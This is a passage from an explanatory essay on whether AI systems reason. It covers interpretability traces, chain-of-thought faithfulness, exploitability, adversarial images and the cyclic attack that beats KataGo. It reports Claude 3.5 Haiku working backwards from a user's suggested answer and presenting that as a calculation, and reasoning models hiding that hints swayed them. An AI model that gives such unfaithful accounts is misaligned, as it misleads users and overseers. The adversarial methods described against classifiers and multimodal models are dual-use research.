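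Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all attempts succeeded. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are well known and probably appear in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. That is fair, but their own test is limited too, because someone who understands the puzzle perfectly can still slip when listing hundreds of moves without looking at the pegs. A model's success rate can also collapse as disks are added, even if its ability to choose a move stays the same. A model that gets 99% of moves right would finish five disks about 73% of the time (0.99³¹) but eight disks only about 8% of the time (0.99²⁵⁵).

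A constant rate of slips doesn't explain all these results. Claude made more than 100 correct moves in a row with ten disks, but went wrong before the 50th with twelve. In River Crossing, it made only about four correct moves before an error. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that longer River Crossing puzzles are rare on the internet, so few appeared in the models' training data. If so, the models had not learned a general method for such puzzles, much as AlphaZero had not learned a general principle for locked chess positions.

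Somewhat later models also became much less accurate on harder puzzles. *BeyondBench* (2025) found that models that solved 80 to 90% of four-by-four Sudoku grids solved fewer than 10% of nine-by-nine ones, and that GPT-5 scored 71.68% on the hardest group of tasks. But Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI blames Apple's results on a quirk in how developers trained models that are now obsolete, and says models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026).

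### The mathematics of 2026

Since then, language models have solved problems that no person had solved. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI disproved a conjecture, about 80 years old, on how many pairs of points in a set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or given it a program to search through proof strategies. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the proof was the first by an AI that the top mathematics journal would probably have published if people had produced it alone.

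OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August, and its solutions cost about $2,000 in total to find. On 6 October the company published results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that 63% of the published results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Only about a fifth are counterexamples. Most of the rest prove or disprove a general statement, which usually takes a longer argument than checking one example.

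Later that month OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. The conjecture is, roughly, that a wave can concentrate very strongly but only for a short time, so at a typical moment the concentration is much milder. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. Yang (2026), reporting for the Chinese news site DoNews, writes that the key was a new auxiliary differential equation. The model produced the proof on 18 October, and by the next day a version existed in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that every line of a proof follows from earlier ones.

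Scores on set problems rose just as fast. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems from Epoch AI. The best score in July 2025 was about 5%.

These results show that language models can get hard problems right. They also rule out the simplest alternative to reasoning, which is looking up the answer, because nobody had written these proofs before. But a model may still rely heavily on earlier work. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes one of the August proofs, which proves a statement that Yuen had partly proved in 2016. The new proof starts where the 2016 paper stopped and goes further with techniques that Yuen thinks specialists, collectively, probably already knew. Most human proofs also build on earlier results and known techniques.

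The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that he suspects reasoning models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. In his view, a model retrieves pieces of text that resemble reasoning and stitches them together until it has a plausible result, which something else can then check. This could explain why the models are best at mathematics and programming, where results are easy to check. But the process he describes may itself be a form of reasoning. In a long proof, each retrieved piece has to fit what the model has already established, and one false step usually ruins everything after it. The model meets the weak definition if it chooses each piece because of what the earlier ones proved, but not if it blindly produces thousands of combinations and an outside program discards the bad ones. The Lean check cannot distinguish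 between these cases because it applies only to the finished proof, so researchers have to examine the models' computations to learn how they found it.

### Steps inside the network

In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for parts of the network out of units called features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it". They then graphed which features influenced which others on the way to an answer, and checked the graph by changing features in the real model.

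Researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered "Austin" without writing any intermediate text. A graph of the model's internal features showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". This is evidence that the model did not rely only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Changing an intermediate result also changed the answer, as it had in the experiments on Leela's chess network. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

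The model also planned ahead when writing verse. After a first line that ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" became active before the model began the second line, which it then ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, it ended the line with "habit". When they inserted features for "green", it wrote a different line that led naturally to "green". Although a language model produces one token at a time, this one had already chosen the last word of the line and picked the earlier words to lead to it.

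The model's arithmetic was less like a person's. To add 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the size of the sum while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from people's writing, and learned to add separately.

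These are small examples from a model that is now old, and Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, a 2026 conference paper, applied similar graphs to the individual steps of a written solution. The graphs of correct and incorrect steps differed enough in structure for a separate program to predict which steps were wrong. In one case a model multiplied too early, and suppressing a single feature connected with multiplication corrected the mistake. Nobody has published such a trace for a model discovering a research-level proof.

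### Whether the written steps carry the answer

Written steps are easier to edit, but the results can be hard to interpret. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 by adding 340 and 68, and someone changes the 340 to 350. A model that relies on this step should answer 418. But an answer of 408 doesn't prove that the model ignored the step, since it may have corrected the error. Deleting steps partly avoids this problem. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study from Northeastern University and Berkeley in which 30 to 60% of the steps that open reasoning models wrote had very little effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of the steps hardly reduced accuracy.

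Some experiments suggest that the words a model writes before answering may not matter at all. In 2024 researchers at New York University trained networks to write rows of dots before answering, and the dots worked about as well as a readable chain of thought. Dots can help because each extra token gives the network another pass of computation, whatever the token means. Kambhampati's group trained models on a formal problem with written solution steps. Models trained on wrong or irrelevant steps solved the problem just as well as those trained on correct ones. Kambhampati compares the text to mumbling to oneself as a way to jog one's memory.

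It is hard to know how far these results apply. The networks in the experiment with dots were small, needed special training to use the dots, and solved problems whose parts a network can work on at the same time. A network cannot do this with a proof whose tenth step needs the result of the ninth. The software engineer Sean Goedecke makes a related objection to another experiment, in which researchers trained a small network to shift letters of the alphabet and concluded that chains of thought are a kind of mirage. Goedecke calls this task computation rather than reasoning, because he thinks reasoning involves choosing between options and dropping a bad one, which the task gave the network no chance to do.

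The importance of the reasoning text a model writes probably depends on how hard the problem is for the model. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites recent work in which models had reached an answer before they began to write. It also cites an experiment that corrupted individual steps and showed that the last 15 to 30% of a chain no longer affected the answer. Text written after a model has computed the answer isn't needed to reach it. Neither finding shows that a model could solve a long new problem without the text.

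### What a chain of thought leaves out

Even when a model's answer depends on its written steps, those steps may leave out something else that influenced it. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes a 2025 experiment in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a particular answer. A hint might be a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C, or a marked answer hidden in the question's formatting. When a model switched to the hinted answer, presumably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

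Later tests of open models gave higher but very uneven rates. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the experiment and found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 74.8% of the time. The hints were more explicit than in the original, the standard for counting an acknowledgement was looser, and the company serving the model may have updated it. The two results for nominally the same model differ by 36 percentage points, so no single figure deserves much confidence. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports 2026 results from 12 open models that range from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's training predicted its rate better than its size did. Even at DeepSeek-R1's higher rate of 74.8%, about a quarter of the influenced answers did not mention the hint.

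Outsiders cannot run this test properly on the strongest models because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' original chains of thought. For the disproof in May, OpenAI released a summary that two people had rewritten with the help of another model. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the 372 October results come with even a compressed account of the model's attempts. Yuen found the document for the August proof "interesting but opaque".

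Lindsey and colleagues describe a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's written working omitted the source of a number. They asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand as 4. The model could not calculate the cosine, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied by 5 and confirmed the user's answer. A graph of the model's internal steps showed that it had worked backwards from the user's 4 to get 0.8, then presented the result as a calculation. The model did take real steps, in which one number depended on another, but its text reported them in the wrong order.

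Training does little to make models report their steps accurately. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct final answer regardless of the text before it. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts whether it encourages faithful chains of thought. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a study in which such training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy stayed the same.

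However, a chain of thought can omit a hint and still contain the work that a model needed to do. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment in 2025 with more complicated hints, which the models could use only by working through them. The chains of thought then almost always showed that work. A model can follow a professor's opinion without writing any steps, so the text may show no trace of it. People also give unfaithful reports of their reasoning. In a well-known experiment from the 1970s, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the one on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and hardly anyone mentioned its position. A false report of this kind shows that a person or a model is bad at describing its own reasoning, but it can still reason well.

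### Melanie Mitchell's objection

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, accepts most of this evidence but remains cautious. She told Quanta Magazine that chains of thought improve results, but that the text does not necessarily reflect what happens inside the model and much of it can be removed without loss. In the Quanta podcast interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI an alien kind of intelligence that learns and reasons very differently from people. She therefore wants researchers to test it the way psychologists test babies and animals, who can't explain themselves either.

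Mitchell warns that a system can do well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Her favourite example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse had been reading people's faces, since it failed when it could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer. She gives a recent parallel, in which an AI system answered questions about scientific diagrams very well. It could still answer after researchers removed the diagrams, because the wording of the questions gave the answers away. Mitchell's own group found that reasoning models sometimes solved visual puzzles with superficial shortcuts instead of the general rule being tested.

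Mitchell recommends changing the test items, running control experiments and studying failures. She also distinguishes performance from competence. A student can pass a test by memorising the solutions, or fail it from nerves despite understanding the material. The distinction matters to both sides of the argument, because a model may solve a familiar problem without having the general method, or have the method and still lose its place after 40 moves of the Tower of Hanoi.

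She is less sure what to make of the new mathematics. She considers it creative to combine two distant ideas successfully, as the disproof in May did. But she compares OpenAI's model with EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's decades-old program, which combined ideas by the hundred and left a person to find the few good ones. She would like to know how many wrong paths the model took and how it recognised the right one. She also wonders whether success in mathematics, like Deep Blue's victory at chess, will lead to little in other fields. The comparison with Deep Blue seems weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the model that disproved the conjecture was general-purpose.

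Language models may still reason even if Mitchell is right that they reach their answers in an alien way. Block made the same point about Martians, and the weak definition doesn't require steps to resemble human ones. Adding 36 and 59 by combining an estimate with a last digit is unusual, but the answer depends on both parts. Stephen Downes (2026), replying to Quanta's essay, suggests that reasoning may not be a chain of logical steps at all, and that people describe it that way afterwards because the account is tidy. If so, critics are holding models to a standard that human thought doesn't meet either. Mitchell's evidence better supports the conclusion that people should not assume they know how a model reached its answer.

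The difference between language models and human reasoners matters most for predicting the models' mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others, in patterns not seen in people. In *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell (2026) observes that a person who has one skill often has similar ones, but that this is not true of these systems. Someone who can prove a theorem about waves can almost certainly add up kiwis without being misled by a remark about their size. A language model's proof is much weaker evidence that it can do the same.

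## Manipulation, exploitability and robustness

Someone who can predict a system's mistakes may be able to cause them on purpose. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the definition, which philosophers dispute even in cases involving only humans.

### Manipulation between people

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to change her plans. He has tried giving her reasons and is unwilling to use force. He might exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. People call all of these manipulation, and distinguish it from both rational persuasion and coercion.

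One proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would fit if it worked as people imagine, because a hidden message would make someone buy a drink without deliberating. But Irving's tactics don't bypass reason, since Tonya can still think about what he tells her and decide. Some philosophers therefore require only that the influence be hidden. This definition covers exaggeration but not nagging, because a parent whose teenager nags for a new phone knows what the teenager is doing. Others count all non-rational influence as manipulation, which includes too much. Dressing well for an interview gives the interviewer little rational basis for a judgement, but it seems odd to call it manipulation.

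Massimo Renzo almost reverses the proposal that a lack of reasoning makes AI easy to manipulate. In his view, a manipulator needs the other person's ability to respond to reasons, and turns it against them. In *Othello*, for example, Iago leaves a handkerchief where it will make Othello suspicious, and the plan would fail if Othello drew no conclusions from what he saw.

Another account treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that does not suit the situation, or too much attention to something unimportant. This fits Iago well but peer pressure badly, since teenagers who push a friend to smoke may not deceive the friend about anything. Some philosophers therefore describe manipulation as pressure, somewhere between persuading and forcing. For example, a patient may take a drug only because the doctor will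 be upset otherwise. Most of them claim only that some manipulation is pressure, which leaves open what pressure has in common with trickery.

Joel Rudinow defined manipulation in 1978 as trying to influence people's behaviour by deception or "by playing upon a supposed weakness". Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition can cover every case. He thinks that calling an influence "manipulation" involves a metaphor of one person operating another like a mechanism.

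### Manipulating something that cannot reason

The metaphor causes trouble when the target really is a mechanism. If manipulation bypasses reason, a thing without reason has none to bypass. Someone could exploit it, or operate it as a pilot manipulates the controls of an aeroplane, but could not manipulate it as Irving manipulates Tonya. Renzo's account has the same consequence, because manipulation on that account turns the target's ability to respond to reasons against it, and such a thing has no such ability. On either account, a lack of reasoning would make AI impossible to manipulate rather than easy to manipulate.

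The objection to the word "manipulation" is fair, but it hardly lessens the worry, because exploiting a system can do just as much harm as manipulating it.

The objection also doesn't apply to every program. Programs that search do reason in the weak sense, and an opponent can use that reasoning against them. Suppose a chess program wrongly evaluates a certain kind of locked position as winning. Its search will correctly find the moves that lead there, and unless it searches far enough ahead to discover the error, searching well only helps it reach the bad position. This is close to what Renzo describes. The trickery account can also apply, since a program can be wrong about the board. Pressure has no obvious counterpart in a Go program, which doesn't get tired or want approval.

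For machines, the most useful definition of manipulation is close to Rudinow's: using a system's weaknesses to make it act against its own goal or its user's. This requires the system to have a weakness, but not a mind. It excludes switching a program off or beating it simply by playing better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on the trickery account, less intellectually sophisticated people should be especially vulnerable to manipulation. The claim that a lack of reasoning makes AI easy to manipulate is similar, and testing it requires a measure of how easily a system can be exploited.

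### Exploitability

Game theory provides a measure for two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. A strategy is a complete rule for choosing moves, possibly with some randomness. Each such game has a value, which is the average result when both players play as well as possible. The exploitability of a strategy, as *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it, is the most an opponent can gain against it, minus the value of the game to that opponent:

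exploitability(σ) = max u(τ, σ) − v

Here σ is the fixed strategy, u(τ, σ) is the average gain of an opponent who uses strategy τ against it, and *v* is the value of the game to the opponent. The maximum is over every strategy τ the opponent could use. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) describes the same quantity from the side of the player using σ, as the gap between the value of the game and the strategy's worst-case result.

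Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The value of the game is 0, because either player can guarantee an average of 0 by choosing among the three options at random with equal probability. The table shows the average points per game that three strategies earn against four opponents.

| Strategy | Against constant rock | Against constant paper | Against constant scissors | Against a random opponent | Exploitability |
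|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each option a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock 40%, paper 30%, scissors 30% | 0 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |

The player who slightly favours rock loses to constant paper 40% of the time and beats it 30% of the time, for an average of −0.1 points a game. No other opponent does better against this player, because the result of mixing the three options is an average of their individual results.

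All three strategies break even against a random opponent, so testing them against one could not tell them apart. They differ only in the worst case, when the opponent chooses a strategy that exploits the player's weakness. Researchers call worst-case performance robustness. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that testing game programs against a fixed set of opponents can reward brittle programs, which have learned to exploit those opponents' particular flaws but remain exploitable themselves.

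A person who rolls a die to choose rock, paper or scissors with equal probability can't be exploited, and needs no reasoning to play this way. The same is true of a program that plays from an endgame table. But the person also gains no advantage, on average, against an opponent who always plays rock.

Nobody can calculate the exploitability of a strong Go program, because that would require finding its best possible opponent in a game with about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Researchers can instead train an attacker and measure how often it wins. Wang and colleagues point out that this gives a lower bound on exploitability, so a successful attack proves that a program is exploitable, but the program may still be exploitable if the attack fails. They also note that any Go program must have some weaknesses, since perfect play is impossible in practice.

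In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) therefore use three more practical standards. Nobody should be able to lead a Go program into game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. Training a successful attacker should take a lot of computing, and the program should be able to overcome its weaknesses efficiently by searching more. A program could meet all three standards and still fall far short of perfect play.

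### When a weaker player beats a stronger one

In some games, A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, although people often assume that players can be ranked from strongest to weakest. Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive in this way, and *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) gives certain sets of dice as another example. Suppose that each of three dice has three numbers, each on two faces. Die A has 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7. If the higher roll wins, A beats B five times in nine on average, and B beats C and C beats A just as often. The dice therefore have no order of strength, and giving each a single rating would hide this.

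In games like Go and chess, some strategies are stronger overall than others, but strategies can also beat each other in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, compare these games to a spinning top. Its height represents overall strength, and its width represents the number of cycles among strategies of that strength. The top narrows towards the tip, so cycles should become rarer among very strong players. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found this shape in data from real chess, partly by counting cycles of three. The count uses a table M, with a 1 wherever the row's strategy beats the column's and a 0 everywhere else. The diagonal of M × M × M then gives the number of three-way cycles through each strategy. For rock-paper-scissors, each diagonal entry is 1.

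The attack on KataGo revealed a cycle of the kind expected to be rare among strong players. KataGo beats professionals but loses to an attacker that amateurs can beat. Wang and colleagues look for such a cycle when judging an attack, because it suggests that the attacker has found a specific weakness rather than become the better player.

Cycles can also make self-play fail. Suppose a program always plays rock, and its developers train a new version to beat it. The new version plays paper, the next plays scissors, and the one after that plays rock again. Each version beats the one before, yet every version has an exploitability of 1. Idealised forms of self-play provably lead to a strategy that nobody can exploit, but this guarantee doesn't cover programs whose training falls short of the ideal.

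### Altered images

Anyone who supplies a picture to an image classifier, a network that labels what pictures show, can choose the picture to cause a mistake. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, a term from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). In one of the paper's tests, a network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly after random noise had made them hardly readable. Changes about a sixteenth as large, chosen to mislead a particular network, reduced its accuracy to 0%. This is a clear example of the gap between average-case and worst-case performance.

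The most famous example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). A network called GoogLeNet classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then changed each pixel value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary digital image can record. A person sees the same panda in the altered picture, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

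Goodfellow and colleagues explained how such small changes can have such a large effect. Suppose that a classifier multiplies each of *n* pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker raises a value by ε wherever its weight is positive and lowers it by ε wherever its weight is negative. Every change then pushes the total in the same direction, and the total rises by

ε × m × n,

where *m* is the average size of the weights. A small colour picture has about 150,000 values. If ε is 0.007 and every weight has a size of 0.01, the total rises by 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the total by only about 0.03. Real networks have many layers, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like this simple sum for the same thing to happen.

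"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" treats classifiers' failures on slightly altered inputs as a sign that they do not learn the true concepts behind their labels. It compares the classifiers to a Potemkin village, a false front that works well on natural pictures but is exposed by unusual ones. The paper also tests adversarial training, in which a system is trained on attacks so that it learns to withstand them. This reduced a network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the trained network's average confidence was still 81.4% when it was wrong.

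### Image recognition in 2026

Adversarial training is still the most widely studied defence, but it provides only partial protection. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the most robust model classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. The robust model's accuracy falls to 75.28% under a standard set of attacks that can change each pixel value by about 3% of its range.

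The problem is worse on ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. Thirty robust models averaged 73.12% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 46.69% under attacks half as strong, while the best ordinary model reached 91% on unaltered pictures. About half of this 18-point gap comes from the best ordinary model's better design. Compared with ordinary models of matching design, the robust ones lost 8.5 points.

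Protection against one kind of attack may not help with another. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes an earlier test of 16 defended models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Against the most effective of these, the models did worse than random guessing.

Robust classifiers can also label pictures differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (November 2026) studied four robust ImageNet classifiers, the best of which falls from 79.7% accuracy to 62.3% under attack. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that pairs of these classifiers disagreed about, so that one might favour "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier agreed with people about half the time on the pictures it and another classifier disagreed about. The design almost guarantees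 this average, because each person's answer matches exactly one of the two classifiers. The results from 17 other robust classifiers, which the researchers had not used to make the pictures, are more informative. These classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

Leading language models that accept images are vulnerable too. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used altered images to mislead ten of these models 77.1% of the time on average. The rate was 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 81.6% for Claude 4.6 and 80.9% for Gemini 3.1. The changes were hard for people to see, and the researchers did not need access to the models' weights. In an example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

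Some models resist attacks better than their predecessors. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested small OpenAI models on altered pairs of pictures and captions. One attack succeeded about 69% of the time against two GPT-4.1 models, but 33% and 47% of the time against two GPT-5 models. However, Nie and colleagues found that increasing a model's reasoning effort did not reliably protect it against their altered images and could even strengthen the attack.

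## How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

An attacker at Go has much less freedom than someone altering a picture to mislead a classifier, who can change every pixel. The Go attacker can only place stones or pass, and its opponent replies to every move. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo as their target because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Self-play should already have exposed its easy-to-find weaknesses.

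### How the attacker learned

The researchers let the attacker run KataGo's network on any position but not read the network's weights. Anyone with a copy of a Go program has at least this much access. KataGo stayed fixed, so it could not learn from its losses.

The attacker was the same type of program as KataGo, but its network had only about 1 million weights, compared with 47 million in the KataGo network it attacked. The researchers had it play against a frozen copy of KataGo, because self-play would have produced an ordinary Go player. They trained it only on its own moves so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

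They also changed the search. Ordinary search looks for good replies by the opponent, and a trap does not work against a good reply. In the earlier choice between two moves, A led to +3 or −5 depending on the reply, so minimax preferred B, which guaranteed 0. Suppose the attacker knows that this particular opponent picks the reply worth +3 nine times out of ten. Then A is worth

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−5) = 2.2

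on average, which is more than B can give after either reply. The attacker's search therefore took the opponent's replies from KataGo's own policy network. This predicts KataGo well when it plays without search, but makes it look weaker than it is when it searches. The researchers also tried simulating KataGo's whole search for every reply. That multiplies the cost by the number of visits KataGo uses, so they kept it for small experiments.

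An attacker that starts with random weights loses nearly every game against a strong program, so it has little to learn from. KataGo's past networks are public, so the researchers started the attacker against an early one and moved to a stronger one each time it won more than half its games. After the attacker reached KataGo's strongest network, they gradually increased that network's search, eventually to 131,072 visits per move.

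### The premature pass

The first attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network of 2022, which played without search. Training the attacker took only 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo.

The attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. KataGo then passed, and the attacker passed too, which ended the game. Under the rules in use, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones are bound to be captured. The attacker's corner contained no enemy stones, so it counted in full.

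In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and it won the three games in which it did not pass. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and its predicted winning margin averaged about 135 points, when it was one move away from losing by about 86.

Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them before counting, and KataGo would have won. Wang and colleagues reject some people's suspicion that KataGo was only following this human custom, because it had trained under the rules used in these games, received them as input, and had its optional features for human-style play switched off. Still, the weakness is narrow, and a little search removes most of it. The attacker's win rate fell to about 15% when KataGo used eight visits per move. An attacker that simulated KataGo's search won 88% of games at eight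 visits, but only 8% at 16.

A simple program also exploited the weakness without any learning. It played random moves around the edge of the board and won 45% of its games when KataGo played black and did not search.

The researchers fixed the problem by adding a rule to KataGo's code that forbids passing while KataGo has a legal move outside territory it can no longer lose. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games. But the rule created a new weakness. In some corners, whichever player moves first loses stones, so both should leave the area alone and pass at the end of the game. The modified KataGo could not pass, so it had to play the losing move. Another attacker learned to set up such corners repeatedly, though it lost to the unmodified KataGo.

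### The cyclic attack on the board

Wang and colleagues then repeated the whole training process against the modified KataGo. This time the attacker found the cyclic attack, in which it gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures it. An expert player on the team analysed a typical game in which KataGo played Black at 1,600 visits per move.

White's opening moves are poor. Before move 10, KataGo, playing Black, estimates its chance of winning at above 90%, and a strong human would also prefer Black's position. At move 20, White starts a small, square group of stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead. White's other stones mostly stay near the edge, so Black takes control of the centre.

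Black surrounds the small group with stones that join up into a ring. From move 74, White builds a second ring around the outside, which takes more than 100 moves. Black is so strong in that area that it can apparently safely ignore many of White's moves.

Black's ring now has White's stones on both sides and lacks two eyes, so it is open to capture. In such positions, Black can easily save the ring by capturing the white group inside it, which has few empty neighbouring points left, before White finishes the outer encirclement. In this game, Black could still save the ring just before White's 189th move, and someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found a way, but Black plays elsewhere. After move 189 nothing can save the ring, and Black loses the lead it has held since the opening. The remaining 109 moves do not change the result.

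In most of the games it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until late in the game. The estimate then collapsed, often only one move before the capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo can remain confident many moves after the loss has become unavoidable. The attacker's estimates were less confident and changed more slowly.

The expert also looked at ten games that the attacker lost. In all of them, the attacker had set up a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring but gave KataGo time to save it, partly because its search predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search, so it sometimes delayed the capture. In the other six, KataGo broke out of the encirclement. Even these escapes are weak evidence that KataGo had detected the danger, because its moves were mostly ones that any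 player with a large lead might make.

### What more search does

The cyclic attack won all 1,048 games against the modified KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when it used 4,096 visits per move. The modification, a rule against early passes, did not cause these losses, since the attack also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits.

With a million visits per move, the original KataGo lost 82% of 50 games, and with ten million it lost 72% of 50. With so few games, the true rate behind the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. The researchers also had to split the search into 1,024 parallel parts to finish the games in a reasonable time, which weakened KataGo's play somewhat. But ten million visits already take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker used 600 visits per move and did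 not benefit from more, so it was not winning by calculating further ahead.

Wang and colleagues estimated that training the attacker took 14% as much computing as training KataGo. A version from about halfway through training, which had used 7.6% as much computing as KataGo, won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues later made a higher estimate of the computing used to train KataGo, which reduces the 14% to about 10%.

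More search helps KataGo in individual positions. The team's expert took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten. The attacker partly made up for this by setting deeper traps. In games the attacker won against weaker search, it captured the ring an average of about 6.4 moves after KataGo's decisive mistake, compared with 8.4 against ten million visits. The researchers then gave KataGo a billion visits for each of five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

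The attacker might have won more games if it had predicted KataGo's replies more accurately. It lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, and in five of those it had reached a winning position before making a mistake. When the researchers replayed those five positions and let the attacker simulate some of KataGo's search, it found the right move every time, though one position needed 100,000 simulated visits.

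### Amateurs, an expert and other programs

The program that beat KataGo is a weak Go player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at the game, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. He beat the earlier attacker, which relied on KataGo's passing, by more than 250 points in each of two games. The researchers also let the public play the cyclic attacker on KGS, an online Go server, where it ranked about 17 kyu, a novice rank, after more than 2,300 games. The comparison is slightly unfair to the attacker because it chose its moves against people by predicting what KataGo would do. But it had trouble even against older versions of KataGo, so the researchers doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much.

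People can carry out the cyclic attack too. After studying the attacker's games, Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005 without computer help. Someone outside the team had built this program on KataGo, and it was the strongest available on KGS at the time. According to *Human games*, a page of the team's game records, the attack also worked in the game Pelrine lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

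Pelrine also won after giving the program nine handicap stones, which are extra stones placed on the board before the first move. A top professional with that advantage would almost never lose to any human or machine. The handicap made the inner group a little harder to set up because the program's stones surrounded it from the start. Pelrine completed the encirclement at move 141, and although it had many gaps, the program used none of them.

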